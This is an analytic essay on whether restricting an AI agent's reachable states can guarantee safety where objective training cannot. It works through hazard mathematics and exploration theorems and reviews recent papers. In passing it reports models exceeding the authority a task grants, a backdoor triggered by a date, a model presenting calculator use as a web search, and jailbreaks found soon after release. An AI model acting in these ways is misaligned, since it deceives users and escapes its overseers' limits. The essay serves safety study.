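# Can Restricting the States an AI System Can Reach Guarantee Safety Where Training on Objectives Cannot?

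## Two kinds of safety specification, and the argument between them

Much AI safety research starts from a safety specification, a statement of what a system must or must not do that is precise enough to check. Specifications come in two broad kinds. An objective-based specification describes what the system should aim for. Developers turn it into rewards, a model of human preferences or written principles, and train the system until its behaviour scores well. A reachability-based specification describes situations that the system must never be able to bring about. Engineers enforce it by removing the actions that lead to those situations, regardless of how training went.

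Research on what AI systems aim for, usually called "alignment", mostly belongs to the first kind. The position paper *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of the word. In the one that grew out of worries about catastrophe, a system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". This definition covers a system's aims but not its abilities. Some researchers now argue for controlling abilities instead, because nobody can fully rule out a bad outcome while the system can still reach it. They borrow their terms from control theory and the study of program correctness.

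### An office agent and its states

Suppose a company uses a software agent, built on a language model, for clerical work, and the agent does one task per step. The company keeps its records in a database with no backup. While the agent has delete rights, each task carries a 1 in 10,000 chance, even after good training, that it irrecoverably deletes the records, perhaps by running a clean-up command in the wrong folder. Without delete rights, the chance is zero. The numbers are invented, but the accident is a standard worry. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) gives a deleted database as its first example of an irreversible action.

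A *state* is a description of the system and its surroundings that contains whatever affects what can happen next. For the office agent, two facts are enough: whether it holds delete rights and whether the records still exist. The state leaves out everything else, including the thousands of words the agent has processed that day. Baheri and Wei compress an agent's whole transcript into a short list of yes-or-no facts, and they assume that, given those facts and the next action, the rest of the transcript doesn't help predict what follows. If the list omits something that does, every calculation built on it will be inaccurate. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses a slightly richer description, with five levels for the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, four for the most powerful tool it has used and three for how reversible its actions are, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 states.

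The *dynamics* are the rule giving the possible next states, and their probabilities, for each state and action. From "rights held, records intact", doing a task leads to "records lost" with probability 0.0001 and back to the same state with probability 0.9999. From "no rights, records intact", every task leads back to where it started. A *policy* is the rule, fixed or learned, by which the system picks its actions. Training normally changes the policy and leaves the dynamics alone, since a file system carries out a delete command in the same way whoever issues it. (The office example treats "do a task" as a single action, so it folds the agent's remaining mistakes into the dynamics.)

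A state is *reachable* if some permitted sequence of actions leads to it with probability above zero. It is *reached* if the system enters it during a run. If an office agent holds delete rights for a year without losing any records, the lost-records state was reachable all along but never reached. Reachability depends on which actions are permitted, not on the policy, so training alone cannot change it. Because it also depends on whole sequences of actions, removing one permission may not be enough. If the agent can request delete rights and the company's IT system approves such requests automatically, revoking the rights achieves very little, since the agent can still request them and then delete the records.

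The *unsafe set* contains the states that the system must never enter. Here it contains one state, which is also *irreversible*, or absorbing, meaning that the system cannot leave it. A state can be bad but reversible, like a crashed mail server that a technician can restart, or irreversible but harmless, like having sent a birthday greeting. The main concern is states that are both bad and irreversible, and *Designing for Doubt* (2026) explains why agents create more of them. Someone can correct a chatbot's wrong answer, but a deleted record or a sent message may have consequences that persist whatever the agent does next, and an early mistake of this sort also leaves fewer corrections available later.

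Last comes the *horizon*, the number of steps or tasks over which a claim about safety is made. The office agent with delete rights has a 0.01 per cent chance of losing the records over one task and about a 1 per cent chance over a hundred, so "the agent is 99 per cent safe" means nothing until someone names the horizon. Baheri and Wei write the quantity of interest as

V(T) = P(the state at step t is in the unsafe set, for some t ≤ T),

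where T is the horizon. The unsafe set is unreachable exactly when V(T) is zero for every T and for every policy that uses only permitted actions.

### Pricing the deletion, or removing it

An objective-based specification for the office agent might award one point for each finished task and deduct 5,000 points for losing the records. With delete rights, the expected deduction is 5,000 ÷ 10,000, or half a point per task. If the rights let the agent earn more than half a point extra per task, a policy that keeps them scores better. The objective lets finished tasks offset the risk of deletion, and training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well under that trade-off. Preference ratings and written principles ("protect company data") don't include explicit penalties, but they also work by making some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely.

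Under the reachability-based specification, no permitted action may lead from any state the agent can reach to the state where the records are gone. In practice, an administrator revokes the agent's delete rights and closes the route by which it could regain them. The requirement does not depend on how much work the agent gets done.

The two kinds of specification overlap, because a rule that something must never happen can also be a target for training. Paul Christiano's *learning with catastrophes* keeps catastrophe separate from reward and evaluates a learning algorithm by the probability of catastrophic failure and the total reward if no such failure occurs. An objective can also include reachability. The "relative reachability" penalty that the Future of Life Institute describes takes points from an agent that breaks a vase, because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the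 vase is whole. The dispute is therefore mainly about how to enforce a specification, and whether training can ever ensure that something never happens.

### Safety properties and liveness properties

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided the properties one must prove about a program into two types. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, such as "the agent never loses the records." A *liveness property* states that something must eventually happen, such as "the agent eventually files every invoice."

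When a safety property fails, it does so at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can undo the failure. Stopping a run partway can never show that a liveness property has failed, such as the requirement that an agent eventually file an invoice, because the agent might still file it later. Every property of a program's runs is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property.

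A restriction on states can express only the first type. It can keep the agent away from the lost records, but it cannot get an invoice filed. Baheri and Wei illustrate this with a filter that permits only one action, halting and handing control to a human. This makes the risk of an unsafe outcome exactly zero, but they call the result "safe and useless". A deadline such as "every invoice within 30 tasks" also counts as a safety property, because it fails at a definite step. An engineer who adds a clock to the state can put "30 tasks gone, invoice still open" in the unsafe set, but restricting an agent's actions will not give it the skill to meet the deadline.

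"Safety" in this sense is also narrower than in ordinary speech. An agent that never loses the records may still insult customers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes pairing AI systems with proofs about their behaviour, and specifies in a footnote that it uses "safety" in the broader sense.

### The argument in five steps

The case for restriction has several sources, and different authors supply different parts of it. Put together, it runs as follows.

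1. Training makes bad acts less likely but does not exclude them.
2. So the bad state stays reachable.
3. Chance, exploration or optimisation will eventually reach any reachable state.
4. Some bad states are irreversible.
5. Therefore only unreachability guarantees safety.

**Premise 1** has the most support, and its supporters give quite different reasons for it. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes many alignment methods as reweighting. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and training moves probability towards the answers people prefer. In a common form of training from human feedback, the ideal result multiplies the original probability of each answer y by exp(r(y)/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here r(y) is the answer's reward, and β sets how strongly training holds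 the model to its original behaviour. An exponential is never zero, so if a bad answer's reward is 20β below a good one's, training cuts its odds against the good answer by a factor of nearly 500 million, but not to zero. Dutt and colleagues call such methods "support-preserving" because whatever was possible before alignment remains possible afterwards.

Their qualification "often" matters because many systems discard the least likely words before choosing one, which sets some probabilities to exactly zero. But this cut-off restricts outputs and does not come from training. The more serious worry about this version of the premise is that one part in 500 million may be too small to matter.

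Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, reach the same premise by a different argument. When an agent deletes a user's account, the harm comes from exceeding the authority the user granted, not from the text of the command, and the model's input does not contain that grant. They conclude that the safety of actions "cannot be installed in weights", the learned numbers that make up the model. In one case, a model trained to reject malicious instructions carried out an account deletion in 78 per cent of attacks that lacked the usual warning words, while the model without that training refused. They also report that leading models exceed the authority a task requires in ordinary use, with no attacker present.

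A company could write the grant into the agent's instructions, but Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that an attacker who can put a document in front of the model can imitate those instructions, because they are also text. They state as a theorem that an attacker can always fool a learned rule for telling commands from data if the rule relies on content alone. Their proof sketch comes close to assuming this, since it takes for granted that some text will cross any learned boundary. Their practical claim, that training lowers the rate of successful attacks without giving a guarantee, doesn't depend on the theorem.

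Testing cannot provide the missing guarantee either. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. *A list of core AI safety problems*, also by Dalrymple, notes that a property tested on only part of the state space can fail on the rest. All of this supports the modest reading of premise 1, that nobody can currently show a trained system to be free of bad acts. The strong reading, that no objective could ever produce a policy that avoids them entirely, depends on whether a penalty can have the same effect as a constraint.

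**Premise 2** is true by definition, though it looks like a consequence of premise 1. As long as the company permits deletion, the lost-records state is reachable, even for an agent that would never delete anything. Premise 1 adds the claim that real trained agents are not like that, and the argument uses this claim in the next step.

The argument depends mostly on **Premise 3**, which combines three mechanisms that need separate tests: chance, exploration and optimisation. Chance requires only repetition. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that a very small failure rate still produces many failures when people use a system millions of times. At the office agent's rate, a million tasks spread over many companies would cause an average of a hundred lost databases. Exploration means trying actions to learn what they do, and whether it reaches every state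 depends on how the learning algorithm explores. Optimisation is the search for whatever scores best, which is dangerous if a flaw in the objective gives a high score to the bad state or a path through it. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes an adversarial version, in which malicious AI systems will very likely find and exploit the weakness where no proof of safety exists. Neither paper's argument needs the word "any". Großmann's point is that failures add up, which is a much weaker claim than that every reachable state will one day be reached.

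Hardly anyone disputes **premise 4**. *SafetyDrift* builds it into its model by making "violated" a state that an agent cannot leave. *Structural Impossibility as the Missing Safety Layer in AI Systems* (2026) uses it to argue that monitoring, audits and human review come too late where nobody can fully repair the damage. Which states belong on the list of unsafe states is still an open question, and it is part of the question of whether the model and the list can be trusted.

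Tegmark and Omohundro defend the conclusion most boldly. They call alignment training valuable but inadequate and describe provable safety as the only path to a guarantee, arguing that no AI system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, reaches the same conclusion by analogy. Cheng treats alignment as a form of education, which lowers crime without ending it. Training tries to change a system's intentions, whereas access controls limit its "behavioral space", and Cheng observes that societies rely more on physical barriers as the possible destruction grows. The analogy is a good one, but it doesn't quite show that restriction is the only path to a guarantee. Cheng's own description of how states guard nuclear weapons includes checks by several people, which work only if most of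 those people are trustworthy.

Other writers who favour restriction claim less for it. Bhattarai and Vu promise only that an agent will not carry out forbidden actions through the tools their design controls; a user with permission to send email can still send harmful email. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, credits enforced limits on actions with strong, verifiable guarantees, but identifies anticipating every class of unsafe action in an open-ended environment as the main difficulty. Whether restriction can guarantee safety in practice therefore depends on three further questions: whether anyone can prove that a system stays out of the unsafe states, whether the world model and the list of unsafe states behind the proof deserve trust, and how much useful work the restriction prevents. Großmann accepts that training gives no guarantee and that rare failures accumulate,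 but does not conclude that restriction gives one. A proof about a system's behaviour depends on a specification and a model of the world, and Großmann considers a sufficiently accurate model a strong assumption in an environment that keeps changing.

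## When a reachable state is sure to be reached

Chance is the simplest of the mechanisms in premise 3. If a system runs for long enough, the thought goes, it will stumble into the bad state sooner or later. People who say this may have any of three claims in mind:

1. The bad state is possible, or in other words reachable.
2. The hazard is above zero at every step. The *hazard* is the chance of entering the unsafe set in the next step, given that this has not happened yet. It depends on the policy as well as on the permissions.
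3. The hazard never drops below some fixed positive number, a floor.

An office agent that holds delete rights but never uses them fits only the first claim. Its hazard is zero, so the records remain. Deletion is certain if the hazard stays above some fixed positive number at every step. A hazard that is above zero at every step but shrinks toward zero may not be enough.

### A floor under the hazard

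Suppose there is a number of steps N and a probability ε above zero such that, from every state outside the unsafe set, the system enters the unsafe set within the next N steps with probability at least ε. Then

P(the system stays out for mN steps) ≤ (1 − ε)^m.

The proof divides the run into blocks of N steps. A system that has survived m − 1 blocks begins the next in some state outside the unsafe set, and from there it survives the block with probability at most 1 − ε. Its probability of surviving m blocks is therefore at most (1 − ε)^m, which goes to zero as m grows. The blocks need not be independent. A near miss in one block may make the agent more careful in the next, as long as the risk in each block stays at least ε.

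For the office agent with delete rights, N is 1 and ε is 0.0001. Its chance of losing the records is 1 per cent over 100 tasks, 50 per cent over roughly 6,900, 63 per cent over 10,000 and 99.995 per cent over 100,000.

The floor is guaranteed to exist in a common special case, which probably explains why "every reachable state will be reached" sounds obvious to people who work with such models. Suppose there are finitely many states, the policy never changes, and from every state the policy has some chance of eventually leading to the unsafe set. Each state then has a shortest route to that set. Let N be the length of the longest of these routes, and let ε be the smallest chance, over all the states, of entering the unsafe set within N steps. Both numbers exist because there are finitely many states, so the bound applies.

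A reachable harm is no longer certain if the system can first enter even one state that rules it out. Suppose each of the office agent's tasks also carries a 1 per cent chance that someone at the company sets up a backup, after which no deletion is permanent. The permanent loss is reachable at the start, and its hazard stays at 1 in 10,000 per task until there is a backup. But the backup is a hundred times likelier per task, so it comes first in about 99 per cent of runs, and in those runs the permanent loss never happens. The floor on the hazard also disappears if the policy keeps changing, since the hazard can then change with it.

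### Hazards that fall

Write h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on for the hazards at successive steps. The chance of surviving T steps is the product

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T).

This needs no assumption of independence, because each hazard already takes for granted that the system has survived so far.

Suppose the hazard is 1/n at step n, starting from n = 2. The chance of surviving through step T is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × (T − 1)/T, which equals 1/T because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. This chance is 1 per cent by step 100 and tends to zero as T grows, so the bad outcome is certain to happen eventually, even though the hazard has no positive lower bound.

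If the hazard is instead 1/n², again from n = 2, each factor is (n − 1)(n + 1)/n². Most of the terms cancel again, and the chance of surviving to step T is (T + 1)/(2T). This tends to one half, so half of all runs never fail, even though the hazard is above zero at every step. The chance of surviving to step 100 is already down to 50.5 per cent, so nearly all the failures happen by then.

The two cases differ in whether the hazards have a finite sum. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, though very slowly, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … comes to about 0.645. According to the *Borel–Cantelli lemma*, if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen. If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then with probability one infinitely many happen. To apply this to the office agent, suppose someone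 restores the records after every loss, so that losses can recur. At a hazard of 1/n, the agent loses them infinitely often. At 1/n², it loses them a finite number of times, and in half of all runs it never loses them.

Real records can't be recovered once lost, so the chance that matters is the chance of losing none. It is above zero exactly when the total hazard is finite, provided that no single hazard equals one. Since 1 − h is never more than exp(−h), the chance of survival is at most exp(−total hazard), which is zero when the total is infinite. Conversely, if the total is finite, the hazards after some step add up to less than one half. The chance of failing after that step is at most their sum, so a system that gets that far has a better than even chance of never failing.

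The same condition appears in economics. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models the hazard of human extinction, or of an equally permanent disaster, as technology advances. In continuous time, the chance of surviving to a given date is exp(−total hazard up to that date), so long-run survival is possible only if the total is finite. This requires the world to be "on track eventually to grow ever safer". If technology stops advancing while the hazard is positive, the hazard never falls below that level, and disaster is eventually certain. A falling hazard may not be enough either. In one of the paper's examples, safety measures improve at a fixed rate while technology increases risk. The total hazard is finite if technology grows slowly but infinite if it grows faster, even in cases where the hazard declines throughout.

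A company that never improves its office agent's error rate of 1 in 10,000 is in the same position as the stagnant civilisation, and the probability that its records survive for ever is zero. If its developers halve the error rate after every 10,000 tasks, the total hazard is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2, and the probability rises to exp(−2), about 14 per cent, which is still a poor result for so much work.

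The hazards of real AI agents appear to fall as a task goes on, though the best data concern ordinary failure at a task, not disaster. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. The task length at which it succeeds half the time is then its half-life, and the length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time is about a third of that. Later analyses, described in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), fitted curves of the form exp(−(t/s)^κ), in which s sets the time scale and a κ below 1 means a falling hazard. They found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and Ord changed his mind, concluding that hazards "systematically decline as the task goes on".

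Even with a decline of this shape, the total hazard by time t is (t/s)^κ, which grows without limit for any positive κ, so the chance of success tends to zero as tasks get longer. The decline can still improve the odds substantially. With κ = 0.6, an agent has about a 6 per cent chance of completing a task ten times as long as its half-life, compared with 0.1 per cent if the hazard were constant.

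*Within-task hazards of AI agents* also doubts that the hazard falls at all. If some tasks are hard throughout and others easy throughout, the agent fails the hard ones early. The attempts still running are then mostly at easy tasks, so the average hazard falls even though no single task becomes safer as the agent works through it. Data from many tasks cannot distinguish this effect from a real fall in hazard within each task.

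### Fresh chance and doubt about the system

The same sorting happens when people are unsure what kind of system they have built. Suppose an AI system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in its first month. If every later month carries an independent 5 per cent risk, the risk over five years is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. But the 5 per cent might instead express doubt about the system, with one chance in twenty that it is of a dangerous kind and causes the catastrophe immediately, and otherwise it never will. Then the risk is still 5 per cent after five years. Running more copies does not add to the risk, since all of them are of the same kind.

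Statisticians call fresh chance *aleatory* uncertainty and doubt about which description is true *epistemic* uncertainty. Most real estimates mix the two, and the mixture matters a great deal:

| What the 5 per cent means | Hazard in month 1 | Hazard in month 13, if nothing has happened | Risk over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh chance every month | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| One chance in five of a dangerous system, which then fails with chance 25% a month | 5% | 0.2% | 20% |
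| One chance in twenty of a dangerous system, which fails at once | 5% | 0% | 5% |

In the middle row, the hazard falls even though no system becomes safer, because a year without a catastrophe is good evidence that the system is one of the safe ones.

The objection is correct. Doubt about a system's aims mostly counts once, so the quickest argument for premise 3, which compounds a gut estimate of the risk, fails. But the risk from unforeseen inputs can compound with every question, even if the system has exactly the aims its developers intended. If 1 per cent of possible questions trigger a failure and nobody knows which ones, each new question carries its own roughly independent chance of failure, and the chance of at least one failure in a hundred questions is 63 per cent. One per cent is far too high for a serious system, but at a lower rate it would only take more questions to reach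 the same chance of failure.

It is harder to say how reassuring a record without failures should be. Engineers who run software services expect most failures soon after they switch on new code, and if failures follow that pattern, a few months without one are very reassuring. But an AI system could also behave well because a particular trigger hasn't come up yet. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its hazard is zero for years and then jumps, so its good behaviour in 2031 would give no warning.

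### Agents that modify themselves

Small risks compound most dangerously for an agent that rewrites itself. Suppose it makes a billion modifications, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of destroying whatever kept the agent safe. The chance that it remains safe after all of them is about 10^−434. If the risk per modification is one in a billion, that chance is still only 37 per cent.

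This problem led to research on *tiling agents*, which build successors similar to themselves that go on to build further successors. Researchers want a way to trust a long chain of successors without a new risk at each link, and formal proof is the obvious candidate. If every version proves from the same axioms that its successor is safe, the agent takes one risk, that the axioms are false, instead of a billion separate risks. In the terms used above, proof replaces fresh chance with doubt about the system. The difficulty is Löb's theorem, a result in logic which implies that a consistent and sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An agent therefore can't approve a successor simply because the successor reasons from the same axioms.

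Critics of this programme pointed out that the total risk can stay small if the chance of failure shrinks fast enough with each modification. Chances of 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and so on add up to about 1.1 per cent over an unlimited number of modifications. The reply was that nothing would make independent failure chances shrink unless the agent learns from its changes or gets help from outside.

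Another suggestion was to track a measure of the agent's quality, X, between 0 and 1, where catastrophe occurs if and only if X reaches 0. If each modification leaves X at least as high on average as before, the chance of never reaching 0 is at least the starting value of X, because X never exceeds 1 and so its average can't exceed the probability that it is above 0. An agent that starts at 0.9 therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of never reaching catastrophe, however random the individual steps are. The mathematics is sound, but nobody in that discussion could say what X would be or how an agent would keep its average from falling, and to a sceptic the proposal seemed only to restate the original goal in new notation.

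*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) builds the shrinking error rates into the procedure. It adapts the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful, by replacing the proof with a statistical test on fresh data. The agent has a lifetime error budget, say 5 per cent. The k-th test may wrongly accept a change with probability at most 0.05/(k(k + 1)), which is 2.5 per cent for the first test, 0.8 per cent for the second and 0.05 per cent for the tenth. These limits add up to 5 per cent over infinitely many tests, so the chance of *ever* adopting a change that fails to improve the agent's score is at most 5 per cent, however long the agent runs. Wu and colleagues conclude that a nonzero error rate per attempt does not imply eventual failure.

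The shrinking error budget makes the agent miss more real improvements. In one of their simulations, a test at a fixed 5 per cent level detects a modest real improvement 29 per cent of the time, but by the tenth attempt, the test with the smaller error allowance detects it only 5 per cent of the time. They also prove that if the evidence from each attempt is limited in a certain way, the agent will only ever accept finitely many changes. In another experiment, on settings for a numerical calculation, when the agent adopted every change that passed a quick screening, 76.5 per cent of runs accepted at least one that brought no improvement. None of the runs with the error budget did, though they used about nine times as many evaluations. None of the runs that tested every change at a flat 5 per cent did either, so the experiment is evidence for careful testing rather than for the shrinking budget.

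A "bad" change here is one that fails to raise a chosen score, and Wu and colleagues state that their result does not bound catastrophic losses. The result also holds only if the agent cannot alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much budget remains. That requirement itself restricts which states the agent can reach, so the falling hazard isn't a full alternative to restriction.

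*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee but loses fewer improvements. Its procedure limits the expected proportion of accepted changes that make the agent unacceptably worse over a fixed number of rounds. In experiments with two language models, it cut the average share of inferior updates from 46 per cent to 3 per cent. Limiting this proportion is sensible when changes can be undone, as with a prompt that someone can restore, but it is the wrong quantity to control when one bad change is irreversible, because 3 per cent of a thousand accepted changes is still thirty bad ones.

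### Finite horizons and many copies

No system runs for ever, so limits at infinity may not matter in practice. Over T steps with a hazard of at most h per step, the chance V(T) of entering the unsafe set is at most hT. A company that wants 10,000 tasks from its agent, and will accept a 1 per cent risk of losing the records, therefore needs a hazard of at most one in a million per task, not zero. Similarly, a certificate can cover only a bounded task, which makes it much easier to obtain than one for all time. This is a strong reply to the claim that only unreachability guarantees safety, provided that someone knows how long the system will run and can show that the hazard is low enough.

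The horizon can be shorter in calendar time than people expect. An office agent that does twenty tasks a day takes 500 working days to do 10,000 tasks, but a thousand copies together take half a day. Whether the copies share a horizon depends on the harm. If each copy handles a different company's records, a firm with one agent bears only that agent's risk, however many other firms use the product. But if any copy could do irreversible damage to everyone, for instance by helping someone release a pathogen, the steps of all the copies count towards one total.

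That total is now very large. OpenAI has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each of them sent one message a day, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per message would happen about once a day on average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. These would produce one harmful answer a day on average, with a 63 per cent chance of at least one on any given day.

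Angell and colleagues also tested how often "safe" models give harmful answers when someone repeats a request. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests. Over 10,000 sampled answers per request, it complied at least once with 74 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3 and 18 per cent, so a first refusal was weak evidence that either model would keep refusing.

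### How rare is rare enough

At the other extreme, some reachable events are too unlikely to expect within any realistic period. Ordinary sampling from a language model gives every possible text some probability, unless the least likely words are cut off. A text with a 10^−30 chance per answer is therefore reachable, and because its hazard has a floor, it would appear with probability one over infinitely many answers. But if a billion people each requested a hundred answers a day for a century, the chance that any of them saw the text would be about four in a million billion. Premise 3 is true in this case but has no practical importance. A specification that required every such text to be unreachable would rule out ordinary sampling.

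This case seriously weakens the usual argument for restriction, because it shows that "reachable" can include things not worth preventing. But it is less reassuring than it looks, because almost any *particular* long text is this improbable, including the ones a model actually writes. If each word of a 200-word answer had a one-in-two chance, the whole answer would have a probability of about 10^−60. Dangerous instructions can be worded in a vast number of ways, so the risk depends on the combined probability of all of them, which may be large even if each wording's probability is negligible.

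Somebody also has to show that the combined probability is nearer 10^−30 than 10^−7, and direct testing can't do that. OpenAI tests new models by "deployment simulation", which replays recent conversations up to the user's last message and has the unreleased model write the next reply. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages. It adds that a million-sample run would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. The chance of missing it is about 90 per cent, yet with a billion conversations a day the failure would occur a hundred times a day.

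Above that limit, the estimates are useful but vary in accuracy. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate measured later was 35.2, a factor of 21 higher. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated environment and real use, such as in the sampling software or the tools.

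For rarer failures researchers have to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, begin with the *elicitation probability* of a query, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Over n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to p_n, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n),

which has the same form as the product of hazards. Much of this risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a small test set is likely to miss the worst of them. But the highest values follow a pattern. If each probability p is converted to the score −log(−log p), the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly along a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to read off the worst query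 in a much larger deployment.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 computer-generated queries for each substance. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because that takes little computation. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The method's forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model. Low forecasts matter because they create false confidence. They also found that the total risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability.

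A 50-fold error is serious for a failure whose probability is close to the acceptable limit. It would hardly matter for a failure with a probability of 10^−30 if the straight line held that far out, but nobody has checked whether it does. The largest deployments in these experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test, and Jones and colleagues assume throughout that deployment queries resemble the test queries.

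That assumption is the weakest part of any argument from small probabilities. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewording of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the chance of rare behaviours, such as extremely long or repetitive answers, in twelve models. Their estimates vary widely with the distribution of prompts, and they treat each estimate as a property of the model and the prompts together. Hilton points out that catastrophic failures that random sampling would never find can become much more likely when the inputs change. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to estimate such probabilities without running the model on concrete inputs, so nobody has to find an input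 that triggers the behaviour first. According to Hilton, experiments of this kind have so far used very small language models, with one to four layers.

So a probability of 10^−30 applies only to a particular population of prompts. If it comes from ordinary users' questions, it doesn't hold for an attacker who searches for the one prompt that makes the text likely. It also doesn't hold for a learner that must keep trying every action, because such a learner seeks out the rare cases itself.

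## Exploration: agents that must try everything

A system that learns by trial and error can reach a bad state through its own exploration, not only by chance, because it learns by trying things whose results it can't yet predict. The strongest formal version of premise 3 concerns learners of this kind. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that an agent that explores enough to guarantee good long-run results, whatever world it faces, will eventually cause every event that remains within its power, including its own destruction if that remains within its power.

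### What the theorem assumes

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives an observation and a reward, here a number between 0 and 1. What happens next may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the state is the entire history. The agent knows only that its world is *computable*, meaning that a computer program could calculate its probabilities. This assumption rules out very little. A computable world can change its rules on a particular date or contain irreversible states.

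The *value* of a policy is the weighted average of the rewards it can expect from now on, with the distant future counting for less. The highest possible value is 1. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable world, the agent eventually does as well as any policy could from the agent's current position. Exactly, in every computable world,

V*(h_t) − V_π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1,

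where h_t is the history up to step t, V_π is the value of the agent's policy and V* is the value of the best policy from there. The words "from the agent's current position" make this standard very forgiving. An agent stuck for ever in a state with no reward meets it perfectly, since no other policy would do better from that state.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, introduced the standard and proved that no agent could meet it. According to Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, this result covers policies that never choose at random. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* later presented Inq, an agent that explores at random and meets the standard provided that it gives little weight to the distant future, so the theorem applies to at least one agent in theory.

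An event is *accessible infinitely often* if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it. Exactly, there must be

- a situation τ that a program can recognise from the history and that recurs infinitely often, and
- a computable policy, a number of steps k and a probability ε above zero, such that following the policy for k steps from τ always causes the event with probability greater than ε.

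If these don't exist, the event *becomes inaccessible*. Accessibility requires more than reachability, which requires only one path with some chance of success. Suppose the office agent can issue the delete command itself. Then τ is "delete rights held, records intact", the policy is to issue the command, k is 1, and ε can be close to 1. If the company permanently revokes the rights and leaves no other route, τ stops recurring and the deletion becomes inaccessible.

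Finally, the *No Heaven Assumption* requires that no course of action in the true world leads to near-perfect rewards forever. Formally, with probability 1, the limit superior of V_π(h_t), the highest level to which the value keeps returning, is not 1. Perfect rewards may still occur infinitely often, as long as they don't fill nearly the whole period that the agent cares about. This condition is mild, and an office agent that keeps failing one task in twenty would satisfy it.

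Theorem 1 states that if the true world satisfies the No Heaven Assumption and the agent's policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event E, with probability 1, E happens or becomes inaccessible.

### Why the agent can never stop trying

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some situation recurs infinitely often, and that the agent has tried a certain action in it five times and will never try it again. A second world could behave exactly like the true one until the sixth try, after which every reward is 1 forever. This second world is computable because it is the true world with a counter and a switch added.

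The agent never tries the action a sixth time, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves the same way in both. By the No Heaven Assumption, its value stays below 1 by at least some fixed margin. But in the second world, the best policy is worth exactly 1 whenever the situation recurs, because one more try would bring perfect rewards. The gap between the agent's value and the best value therefore doesn't shrink to zero, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal in that world, which contradicts the starting assumption. The same reasoning works for any number in place of five, so the agent must try the action infinitely often.

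Cohen, Catt and Hutter extend this to longer sequences one step at a time. If the agent carries out the first two steps of a plan infinitely often, it has infinitely many opportunities to add the third, and a world that rewards the completed plan gives the same contradiction. They call the result the Try Everything Lemma.

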